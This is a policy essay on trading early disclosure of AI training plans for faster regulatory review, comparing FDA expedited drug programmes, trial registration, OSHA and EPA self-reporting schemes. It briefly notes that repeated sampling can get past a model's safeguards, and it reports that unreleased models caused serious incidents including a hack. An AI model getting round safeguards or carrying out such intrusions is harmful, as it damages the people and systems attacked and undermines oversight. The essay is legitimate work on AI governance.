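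Extra computation at the time of use has a similar effect, because a user can let a model try repeatedly. If a model has a 1 percent chance of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true figure may be lower. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate such figures from a small number of attempts, and notes that repetition may also make it easier to get past a model's safeguards. The method needs a model to sample from, so it could help a reviewer after training but not a developer writing a plan.

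Some gains come from techniques invented after the run starts. *Certified Safe* gives the example of step-by-step prompting, which raised the abilities of every sufficiently capable model at once. A useful forecast would therefore state its conditions, such as the tools, the number of attempts and the later training it assumes. Without them, a prediction of "40 percent on a hacking test" could be right in the developer's own test but far below what a determined attacker could get from the model.

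### Time to prepare

A regulator could use the firmer parts of a filing even if the forecast were of little use. If it learns in January that three developers will finish training in July, it can reserve secure computing and hire enough testers for all three models before they arrive. Belfield suggests that such notice could even speed up the evaluation. This is the best argument for tying faster review to early disclosure.

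The forecast matters more when the regulator decides which tests to build. Tests for biology and hacking need different experts and facilities. The regulator wastes some effort if a predicted danger never appears, but it may have no suitable test ready for a danger the developer failed to predict.

Experiments with human participants need the most notice. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a large study of whether a model helps people do harm can take months to plan, run and analyse. With early notice, a regulator could recruit participants, equip a laboratory and settle the procedure before the model existed. But an experiment like Active Site's would still need eight weeks with the model, so it would not fit into a 30-day review. The developer could hand over a saved copy of the model during training, but American officials have reportedly discouraged that.

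*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes estimating a new model's harm from its scores on ordinary tests, using the relation between scores and harm in studies of older models. This would be much faster, but the Active Site experiment is a reason for caution. When it took place, several models could already beat most virologists on a written troubleshooting test, yet access to AI gave novices no measurable help in the lab.

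### Holding a developer to its plan

The other benefit of early disclosure is that it makes selective reporting easier to detect, even when the developer's forecasts are poor. Suppose a developer runs twenty tests for dangerous abilities on a finished model and three give alarming results. If it never said which tests it would use, it can publish only the reassuring results or decide that the alarming tests were badly designed. If it named the tests and limits before training, anyone who holds the filing can see whether it later dropped a test or changed a limit.

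Medicine has tried this with trial registration. Before a trial's results are known, the researchers publicly register its "primary outcome", the main measurement they will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within five years. The rule exists because a trial that measures twenty things will, on average, find one "significant" result by chance even if the treatment does nothing.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

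Registration appears to have been strikingly successful. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so they might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier trials if the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparisons don't seem to explain it, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60 and 64 percent). Industry money doesn't seem to either, since it would be expected to push results the other way. Better ordinary care is harder to rule out, because a new treatment has less to add when patients are already doing well. The institute had also become much more involved in running its trials. With so few trials and so many changes around 2000, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the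 drop.

Kaplan and Irvin's study is also weak evidence about commitments made at the outset, which the bargain would require. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened only in 2000 (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022, *Update on the clinical trial landscape*), and Kaplan and Irvin's list shows that 18 of the 25 "registered" trials had begun before then. Researchers registered those 18 trials before publishing but cannot have used that register before starting them.

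Later studies show that researchers can easily break the commitment. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review, found that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in a median of 31 percent of trials across the studies it covered. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found a switch in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of those 104 reports justified it. In a sample of 101 colorectal cancer trials, 23 had switched, and none of the 23 articles mentioned the change.

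Registration made these switches visible to anyone who looked, but it did not stop them, apparently because journals often failed to compare the article with the register. In a stricter format, called a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports much higher for rigour. Some of the gap could arise because more careful scientists choose the format.

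For AI, the comparison suggests that the regulator should agree on the tests and limits before the run and check the final report against them. It also suggests publishing the agreed tests and limits. Outside researchers caught the switches in trials because trial registers are public. If an AI filing were confidential, only the regulator could catch one. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to object to naming their testers in advance, since they already tend to publish this information after training.

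Developers will sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. A test that looked hard in January may be too easy by July, or a new kind of attack may need a new test. The filing could allow dated amendments, each with a reason, as long as the developer still reports the results of the original test.

### Leaks, trade secrets and vague filings

A training plan would be valuable to a competitor, who could use the dates to estimate when the next product will launch and the computing power to estimate roughly what it costs and how good it may be. Belfield notes that a rival could bring forward its own release in response. Companies also guard their training data because rivals might copy their choices and, some critics allege, because disclosure could provide evidence for copyright lawsuits. Details of security measures could help an attacker.

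Belfield proposes publishing what is harmless and giving the rest only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. *Certified Safe* proposes that applicants mark whatever they consider proprietary. These steps limit who can read the filings, but they would also put every leading developer's plans and defences in one office, an obvious target for spies. A regulator would need strong security before inviting such filings. Disclosing the computing cluster's location is a smaller worry, because the largest sites are becoming too big to hide.

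The opposite problem is a filing too vague to reveal anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that sets its threshold for dangerous hacking ability at the automation of powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage". The company names some tests, but the quoted threshold doesn't include a score that would count as crossing it, so after training the company could reasonably argue either that its model had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

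Vague and late registrations are common in medicine too. Of the 559 published trials in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, 74 were registered with a missing or unclear primary outcome, and 92 were registered only after the study ended. If a developer could get a faster review just by filing, it would have a strong incentive to write as little as possible. The regulator would have to be able to reject a vague filing before the training run started, while the developer could still correct it.

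### Models that never leave the company

A review before release cannot cover a model that the company never intends to release. In November 2026 Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and others were debating whether to train them at all.

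The sources are unnamed, but some of what these models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of a recent model to allow for more security. A filing before training could inform this kind of decision.

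An early filing would reach the regulator whether or not the company later released the model, which may be its greatest advantage over a release review. But a company that plans to keep a model internal has no release to speed up, so a faster review is worth nothing to it.

One remedy would be to give faster review only to companies that disclose all their large training runs. A company that hid an internal run would lose the faster review for its public products. The rule would have to cover later training as well as the main run, since a company could build a much stronger internal model from one it had already disclosed. Another remedy is to make disclosure compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would do for the risks of internal use.

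Either way, the regulator would need a way to find out what a company had left out. *Certified Safe* argues that secret training on this scale is fairly easy to detect, because few data centres can support it. It describes secret use of a finished model as a much deeper problem and suggests protecting whistleblowers as part of the answer. A regulator could therefore expect to find out about a large training run more reliably than about how the company's employees were using the resulting model.

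## Drug programmes that trade early information for faster review

In three FDA programmes, a company gives the agency information early and may get a decision sooner. All three begin at a later stage of development than a filing made before an AI training run.

| Programme | What the company hands over | When | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough therapy designation | Early results from patients | Usually before the large final trials | Intensive advice, but no decision date |
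| Real-Time Oncology Review | Key results of the main cancer trial | Before the full application | An earlier start to the review, but no decision date |
| National priority voucher | Manufacturing data, draft labelling and lists of sites | At least 60 days before the full application | A target of one to two months |

### Breakthrough therapy designation

Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation in 2012. To get it, a company sends the FDA early results from patients that suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatment. The agency's 2014 guidance on expedited programmes advises companies to apply by the end of Phase 2, while they can still change the design of the large final trials. The FDA answers within 60 days and has turned down more than half of requests. Companies it turns down continue by the ordinary route and can still seek priority review later.

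A company that receives the designation gets frequent meetings, advice on designing efficient trials and the attention of senior managers. Most drugs in the FDA's older expedited programmes are also eligible for the six-month priority target, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026). The FDA can withdraw the designation if later results disappoint.

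*Efficacy, Safety, and Regulatory Approval of Food and Drug Administration–Designated Breakthrough and Nonbreakthrough Cancer Medicines* (Hwang, Franklin and colleagues, 2018) compared 58 new cancer drugs approved from 2012 through 2017. The 25 breakthrough drugs took a median of 5.2 years to reach first approval, against 7.1 years for the rest. They were not clearly better drugs. Among drugs for solid tumours, the breakthrough drugs delayed worsening of the disease by a median of 8.6 months and the others by 4.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tumours responded in 37 percent of patients on breakthrough drugs and 39 percent on the others. With so few drugs, the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

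The designation also cannot account for the whole 1.9 years. A drug that shrinks most patients' tumours can be shown to work in a small, short trial, and would probably have reached the market quickly without extra meetings. In *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Drugs Granted Breakthrough Therapy Designation*, Puthumana, Wallach and Ross (2018) found that the trials behind breakthrough drugs commonly enrolled few patients, had no control group and relied on surrogate endpoints.

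A later economics paper, *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022), tried to separate the programme's effect from the quality of the drugs. It estimates that the designation shortened late-stage development by 23 percent, or about 11 months for a drug with four years of trials, with no detectable difference in safety afterwards. This is the best evidence here for the bargain's central idea, that talking to the regulator early can save time without an obvious loss of safety. But most of the saving came during the company's own trials, before the FDA's review began, so the AI equivalent would be a developer spending less time on tests the regulator didn't want.

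The FDA does seem to pick better drugs for its expedited programmes overall. Hwang, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Association between FDA and EMA expedited approval programs and therapeutic value of new medicines*, used ratings from independent bodies that judge how much a drug adds to existing treatment. These bodies rated 69 of 153 expedited drugs (45 percent) highly, compared with 15 of 114 others (13 percent). The difference reflects the FDA's good selection, not necessarily any benefit from the extra attention.

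### Real-Time Oncology Review

After the main trial of a cancer drug ends, the company normally spends months assembling its application before the FDA starts its review. Under Real-Time Oncology Review, which the agency's cancer centre began in 2018, the company sends the key results and the data behind them as soon as they are ready. Reviewers can check the analysis and ask questions while the company writes the rest of the application.

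A company applies to join once it has the headline results of its trial. The FDA looks for drugs that are likely to be a substantial improvement, with simple trials and outcomes that are easy to interpret, such as survival. A company that is turned down submits its drug application in the usual way. The ordinary deadline still applies to drugs that are accepted, but the agency decides earlier if it can.

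Drug programmes that receive information early can often finish reviews faster. Under one such programme, the FDA approved new uses of ribociclib, a breast cancer drug, in July 2018, less than a month after receiving the full application. FDA staff later reported that the programme's first 20 approvals, through April 2020, took a median of 3.3 months from submission. The longest took just under six months, about the ordinary target for a priority drug.

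Those figures leave out the work done before submission. Suppose reviewers receive the trial results on 1 March and the complete application on 1 May, and approve the drug on 1 July. The official review lasts two months, but the reviewers have the data for four. Patients still get the drug sooner, because the agency checks the data while the company finishes writing the application. But the time for scrutiny shrinks much less than the official figure suggests.

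The FDA had also chosen drugs that were likely to be quick to review, so some of the speed would have come without the pilot. The pilot began with new uses of drugs already on sale, which the agency's staff knew well. The figures have no comparison group of similar drugs reviewed in the ordinary way.

Even so, this programme's design is the most promising of the three for AI. It speeds up the decision by starting the examination earlier, so reviewers need not skip anything. A developer could do something similar by sending test results from saved copies of a model during training, rather than a plan before training.

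### Early meetings and approval at the first attempt

If early talks help, fewer applications should fail at the first attempt. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs, 2000-2012* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and colleagues, 2014) examined 302 applications for drugs with new active ingredients, half of which failed the first time. Of those 151 failures, 71 later won approval, after a median delay of 435 days.

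Some applications failed for reasons that a meeting could have settled years before. In about 16 percent of the failed applications, the company had not established the right dose, and in about 13 percent it had measured an outcome that did not adequately reflect a benefit to patients. Once a trial is over, the company can fix such a mistake only by running another trial. An AI developer that chose the wrong safety test could run a new one on the same model, often within days, although an experiment with human participants would take much longer.

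It is harder to show that meetings prevent these failures. A 2006 study for the FDA by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that companies that had met the agency at the end of Phase 2 were more likely to win approval at the first attempt. But companies that ask for a meeting may simply be more experienced or have stronger drugs.

### The national priority voucher

The voucher, which the FDA announced in June 2025, promises the fastest review of these programmes. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that a company can apply with a statement of interest of only 350 words. FDA reviewers can also nominate a drug they are already examining, and senior officials have approached companies that had not asked for a voucher.

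Under the FDA's *FAQs*, a company that has received the award must send its manufacturing data and draft labelling at least 60 days before the complete application, and identify its factories and certain study sites. If the agency expects to inspect sites abroad, the company must do this 120 days ahead. The FDA also recommends sending all available trial data early and using no more than two or three factories. Once the application is complete, staff make a shortened check that nothing is missing, then aim to finish the review in one to two months.

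The FDA tightened these advance requirements because of its early experience with the programme. This gives some support to the trade, since the agency evidently needed more information beforehand to work at this pace. Much of the required information also helps with practical planning. A list of factories lets inspectors plan their visits, just as the end date of a training run would let an AI regulator book its testers.

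But a company earns the voucher by having a product that suits one of the government's priorities, which include low prices and American manufacturing. A company whose drug suited none of them would get no voucher, even if it sent in its whole file six months early. The agency records its reasons for each selection internally, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, so a company it passes over may never learn why. The loss could be large, since Marty Makary, the commissioner who created the programme, valued a voucher at $100 million or more.

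### How long the voucher reviews took

The fastest well-documented case is Foundayo, Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill. The FDA approved it on 1 April 2026, 50 days after filing and 294 days before its ordinary deadline, according to the FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002*. ("NME" means a new molecular entity, a drug whose active ingredient is new.)

Both numbers depend on the dates they are measured from. The ordinary deadline was 20 January 2027. If that was the usual twelve months after submission, Lilly's full application arrived around 20 January 2026 and the decision took about ten weeks. Staff had started work by then, since Reuters had listed the pill among the drugs under review on 15 January. The 294 days are apparently a saving against the standard deadline. Against the priority deadline, the saving would still have been large, at about 170 days.

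Other reviews ran late. At least seven had begun by mid-January, and Reuters found from internal documents that four had slipped by weeks or more. In two cases the agency's scientists had raised concerns about safety or efficacy. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, saw this as a very good sign because it showed that the FDA was willing to stop when unsure. The FDA's fact sheet on the programme describes the timelines as flexible targets that reviewers can ask to extend. An AI regulator would want the same freedom, though each extension would make its promise of faster review slightly less valuable to developers.

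The FDA rejected one of the two drugs, bitopertin, Disc Medicine's treatment for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful. The main evidence was a trial in 75 patients, and the agency agreed that the trial had met its primary goal, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*. It objected that the goal was only a surrogate endpoint. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* reported that the decision took four months, twice the longest promised time, and rested on information known when the FDA awarded the voucher. The agency had early access to the file, but it and the company still did not agree on what would count as proof.

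Of the 22 drugs with vouchers, 12 had been approved and nine remained in the programme in November 2026, McGovern reports, so bitopertin appears to be the only rejection. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists only 11 approvals. The missing one is probably Tzield, a diabetes drug that the agency approved in June.

Twelve approvals in thirteen decisions is far better than the one in two that Sacks and colleagues found, but the selection of drugs favoured approval. The FDA considers how complete a drug's results are before awarding a voucher. According to people who spoke to Perrone, reviewers who recommended some of the early drugs deliberately picked ones they could vet quickly. The approvals include a generic antibiotic, a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy and the use of an existing gene therapy in younger children. The voucher may have added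 nothing for at least one drug, the pancreatic cancer treatment daraxonrasib, which the FDA approved at a pace that McGovern describes as typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under the agency's existing methods.

### The dispute over Tzield

Sanofi already sold Tzield to delay the onset of type 1 diabetes, and wanted approval for its use in people who had recently developed the disease. The application had priority status and an ordinary deadline of 21 January 2026. In October 2025 the FDA gave the application a voucher that neither Sanofi nor the reviewers had requested. Staff then set a decision date of 21 November, Reuters reported, but missed it because of reports of side effects, including a death that the agency considered related to treatment.

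In a June 2026 memo, Michael Davis, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, described in unusual detail what happened next. A major addition to the application moved the ordinary deadline to 21 April. The review team presented the case for approval three times to the voucher programme's council of senior officials, which voted each time. At each meeting, Davis's predecessor, Tracy Beth Høeg, objected that the risks outweighed the benefits. On 9 April she told the reviewers she could not approve the drug. The agency missed the April deadline because it planned a public meeting of outside advisers.

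After Høeg left, Davis read the reviews and sided with the staff, who had unanimously recommended approval for patients aged 8 to 17. Their specialists had concluded that the serious infections and other complications in the main trial were unlikely to be due to the drug. They also recommended the FDA's strongest label warning about the risk of reactivating a common virus. Høeg had left no written analysis of her concerns, so Davis had no opposing case to weigh.

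The agency granted Tzield accelerated approval in June, with a confirmatory trial already under way. The decision came almost seven months after the voucher target and nearly five months after the original ordinary deadline. The added material accounts for three of those months, but the programme still failed to speed up the review.

In this case, a senior official held up a drug that the career reviewers wanted to approve, whereas critics of fast review usually worry that political pressure will push a dangerous product through. She may have had sound reasons, but nobody else can judge them without a written record. An AI regulator that negotiated early access in private could leave developers and the public in the same position.

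### Staff objections and claims of favouritism

Perrone spoke to seven current or recently departed employees, who described an agency under strain. About a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year. Lilly wanted the usual 60-day check for missing material cut to one week, and the agency agreed to two weeks. One person involved said that important chemistry data for the pill appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Two senior officials, one after the other, reportedly declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted its legality.

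These accounts are anonymous, and the health department maintained that reviews remained rigorous. The two sides also disagree about who decides. Several people told Perrone that approval came from a vote of senior officials, without staff reviewers taking part. The FDA describes the council's recommendations as non-binding and leaves the decision to its drug and biologics centres. The Tzield memo fits parts of both accounts, because the council voted but the head of the drug centre blocked the approval.

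Two former senior FDA officials have criticised the programme. Peter Stein, who once ran the agency's new-drugs office, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Richard Pazdur, who led the agency's cancer centre when it started Real-Time Oncology Review, argued that the aim should be efficiency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. Before promising a date, he said, the agency should ask which parts of a review it could do faster.

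The allegations of favouritism mostly concern drug prices. When the White House announced that Lilly and Novo Nordisk would cut the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff rushed to vet vouchers for both companies in time for the president's news conference, according to Perrone. RAPS relayed that employees also told STAT News that political appointees had steered vouchers to companies with pricing agreements. Makary had said that career staff would nominate the drugs, but Davis's memo contradicts this, as BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) points out.

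Lower prices are a legitimate aim, and the government had listed affordability among its criteria by October 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects in *Comments to the FDA about the Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* that neither a drug's price nor the location of its factory has any bearing on whether it is safe. It also notes that affordability was not among the four criteria in the original announcement. An AI fast lane could drift in the same way, from rewarding early safety disclosures to rewarding companies that built data centres at home or sold cheaply to federal agencies. A narrow statutory rule giving faster review to any developer that filed a complete plan by a set date would leave less room for this.

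### Congress, the courts and the end of new awards

Congress never specifically authorised the voucher. The FDA relies on its general authority to review drugs. Dan Troy, the agency's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Perrone that the law gives the commissioner broad discretion over how to organise reviews. He expected the programme to be short-lived, because a later administration could cancel it at will.

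No lawsuit against the programme appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Petrie-Flom Center describes who might sue. A company could complain that the FDA refused it a voucher but gave one to a competitor, or that the agency took reviewers off its application to speed up another company's. An injured patient could sue the manufacturer, arguing that the hurried review had left a risk off the label. AI developers could also complain about diverted reviewers if AI had a fast lane.

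In February 2026 Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether officials running the programme were complying with federal ethics rules (Associated Press, 2026). By May he was citing several senior whistleblowers who described a "culture of fear" (Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, 2026), and he raised the prospect of further oversight if Democrats won the House. Democrats have since won control of Congress. The White House has also withdrawn its nominee to run the FDA, so the new Congress will probably choose the agency's next leader (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

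Drug companies have been less hostile than the critics. Industry representatives suggested improvements at a public hearing on 4 June, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program*. Industry groups later asked for more transparency and a plan to make the pilot a full programme, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

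The FDA may have shelved the programme. One source told Reuters that the agency was keeping voucher applications open without acting on them, McGovern reports. Career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine remaining drugs. Three of the last vouchers went to psychedelic treatments in April, a few weeks before Makary left, and it is unclear whether those companies will get the review they expected. They still have their drugs and data, and can still go through an ordinary review. An AI developer in that position would already have handed over its training plan and could not take it back.

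### Results from patients, and plans for a model

A drug company in these programmes usually has results from tests in people. Breakthrough designation requires them, and Real-Time Oncology Review begins after the main trial has produced its results. The FDA can award the voucher at any stage of development, but the review still comes after the trials. Even bitopertin, which the FDA rejected, had been tested in a controlled trial. An AI developer that files before training has only a plan and perhaps some measurements of smaller models.

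## Which developers volunteer, and why it matters

Drug companies choose whether to apply for these programmes, and AI developers would choose too. If only careful developers filed their plans, the regulator would learn most about the models that needed the least attention. According to a well-known argument in economics, this problem can disappear without intervention, because under the right conditions every developer except the worst ends up disclosing.

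### Why the safest developer would speak first

Suppose three developers know the risk scores of their planned models, which are 10, 50 and 90, where a higher score is worse. The regulator knows the three scores but not which developer has which. If all three stay silent, it treats each as a 50, the average. The developer with a score of 10 can do better by proving it, so it discloses. The regulator then knows that the two silent developers have scores of 50 and 90, and treats each as a 70. The developer with a score of 50 now gains by disclosing too. Only one developer is still silent, and the regulator can work out that its score is 90.

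Economists call this process unravelling. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) applied the idea to sellers who know more about their products than buyers do, and Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year. If unravelling occurred among AI developers, the regulator would hardly need to offer a reward for disclosure.

This result holds only if disclosure does not hurt the seller and strong laws against fraud keep sellers truthful, according to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*. Both conditions would be hard to meet for early disclosure in AI. Training plans contain trade secrets. Suppose revealing a plan hurts a developer as much as 30 extra points of risk would. The developer with a score of 10 still discloses, but the one with a score of 50 does not, because disclosure would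 improve its standing by only 20 points, from 70 to 50. Two of the three developers therefore stay silent, and the regulator cannot tell the medium-risk developer from the high-risk one.

Truthfulness is a problem because a developer with a score of 90 could claim a 10. A regulator can check that claim by testing the finished model. Before training, the regulator has only a forecast, which can be wrong without being a lie.

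Unravelling also happens only if staying silent leaves a developer worse off. Under the June 2026 order, a developer that stays out can release its model at once, whatever officials suspect about it. The bargain would make silent developers wait longer, but all for the same length of time. A developer with a score of 90 might prefer to wait 60 days if filing an honest plan would bring its model extra scrutiny.

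In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, argued that unravelling can also stop when outsiders do not know whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are six developers. Three have measured nothing, and their true scores average 50. The other three know their scores are 10, 50 and 90. Of these three, the developers with scores of 10 and 50 disclose. The four silent developers average 60, so the regulator treats the most dangerous developer as only slightly worse than average.

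Before training, almost any developer can say it does not know what its model will be able to do, and usually this is true. The regulator cannot easily tell a company that ran no early tests from one that ran them and disliked the results. It can reduce this problem by asking for facts that every developer must know before it starts, such as the computing power it has reserved and the tests it plans to run, because a developer that left these out could not claim not to know them.

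### Rewarding companies that report themselves

A second theory of why companies might volunteer comes from law enforcement. Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 million, so its expected fine is $100,000. If the agency offers a certain penalty of $90,000 to any company that confesses, confessing is cheaper, and breaking the rule still costs nearly as much as before. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, find two advantages in such schemes. The agency saves the cost of finding the companies that report themselves, and those companies face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

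The offer works only if companies that stay silent face a real chance of getting caught. If that chance falls to 1 percent, the expected fine is $10,000 and nobody will pay $90,000 to confess. An AI regulator that relied on volunteers would therefore still have to look for undisclosed training runs and examine the models of developers that didn't volunteer.

The theory also assumes that companies already know what they have done wrong. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) point out in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that companies often have to search for their own violations, and that searching is risky. An employee may leak the results or a court may demand them, so a company may decide to search less. An AI developer could have the same worry about testing its small models for dangerous abilities, since a bad result would leave a record that it knew about the danger.

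Some evidence suggests that the threat of inspection encourages disclosure. *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007) found that American facilities handling hazardous waste were more likely to report their own violations if inspectors visited them often.

### The FDA's software pilot

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot for companies that make medical software, which changes far more often than physical devices do. The agency wanted to know whether it could judge a company once instead of examining every product in full. A company would open its internal quality practices to an "excellence appraisal". If it did well, its products would get a streamlined review before sale, or possibly none, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* The company would then share data on how the software performed in use.

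FDA limited its pilot to nine companies because a paperwork law requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more parties. According to FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), staff visited companies or met them remotely, and spoke to engineers, security specialists and customer service teams. They gathered about 250 performance measures, on subjects such as complaints, defects, security and how often a company had to withdraw an update.

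The FDA first went back to applications it had already decided and tested whether a summary of a company's appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. Reviewers could work with a short statement that the company had passed or with a detailed report, but mid-length summaries were the least useful and raised more questions than they answered. For new products, the FDA planned to compare its ordinary decision with the one it would reach on a mock application built on the appraisal. Every real application still went through ordinary review, so the volunteers got no faster decision during the pilot and disclosed their practices in the hope of a later benefit.

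The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it could not practically run the programme under existing law. It had limited the formal test to De Novo classification, a route for novel devices with no equivalent on sale, and the nine companies had few products that qualified. Any special requirements it set for one of those products would also have applied to later equivalents, including those from companies that nobody had appraised. The agency could not require participants to supply more than the law already required. They supplied a good deal voluntarily, but in such different forms that staff struggled to build a repeatable method.

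The FDA could have avoided some of the trouble. An outside expert had warned it early on that it lacked the necessary authority, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. The agency also chose not to settle its criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. An AI regulator could avoid both mistakes by obtaining statutory authority and publishing what a filing must contain before it invites any.

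The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace separate checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and a better law would not have changed that. Such checks were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk products. The agency was not yet ready even to say which low-risk products could skip review. A frontier model is novel almost by definition, so a developer's good reputation would be a poor reason to examine its model less. Appraisals could still save time on matters common to all of a company's products. An AI regulator might examine a developer's security and testing procedures once a year, then spend its 30 days on the model itself.

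The pilot provides no evidence about safety outcomes, because no product reached patients through the lighter route. It also differed from the trade considered here, because the companies disclosed their general working practices rather than a plan for a particular product.

### Workplaces that earn fewer inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, has trusted volunteers for much longer. Since 1982, its Voluntary Protection Programs have exempted worksites with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections, though OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. To join, a site must have had injury and illness rates below its industry's average in at least one of the past three years, and must pass an on-site review that usually takes three to five people about four days.

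According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), 32 workers died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of the sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review and placed five on one-year conditional status. Another five withdrew, and three were still under investigation. One of the sites that stayed had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept the programme's highest rating after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

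By 2007, 12 percent of member sites also had at least one three-year average injury rate above their industry's. One site reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found much the same four years later. Of 1,834 participants, 157 had injury rates above the industry average and another 79 had been cited for serious, wilful or repeated violations. Together they made up 13 percent of participants, and most stayed in the program. OSHA's policy could allow a site with high injury rates to remain for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors, and that the vast majority of participants had exemplary systems.

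OSHA may well be right about the majority. If sites had joined at random, many more than one in eight would presumably have had above-average injury rates, so the programme probably did attract safer workplaces. OSHA officials also treated members' low rates, about half the industry average, as the best evidence that the programme worked. But the agency had never compared members with similar non-members, and safe workplaces are the ones that qualify. Any voluntary AI scheme would face the same selection effect.

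The injury rates that sites reported were unreliable. At 35 percent of the sites in GAO's sample with available data, the reported rates differed from those OSHA found on its visits. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. A developer that could lose faster review after a safety incident would have a similar reason to discourage its staff from recording incidents.

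The most useful lesson for AI is that the result of a good entry test becomes less reliable over time. OSHA checked sites carefully when they applied but was slow to remove them when they got worse. Its national office also set regional targets for new members, and membership more than doubled between 2003 and 2008. A frontier developer can change faster than a factory, by adopting a new training method or losing its safety staff, so its eligibility for faster review should probably expire with each model.

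### Companies that report their own pollution

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. A company could avoid the punitive part of the fine for a violation that it discovered through regular self-inspection, reported within 21 days and corrected within 60. It still owed whatever it had gained by breaking the rule. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that had caused, or might cause, serious harm.

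By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA cited such figures as evidence of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 self-reported violations with those the EPA had found by its usual methods from 1994 to 1999. Reporting or record-keeping failures made up 91.5 percent of the self-reported violations and 17 percent of those the EPA had found. In one prominent case, the telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

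The EPA's exclusion of serious harm explains some of this gap. Missing paperwork can also matter, for instance when a fire crew needs to know what chemicals a building contains, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also measured seriousness by the fines the EPA proposed before any discount. The self-reported violations again appeared less significant. An AI regulator that counted filings could be misled in the same way. A developer might promptly report its training dates and the size of its computing cluster but leave out an early test that alarmed its own engineers.

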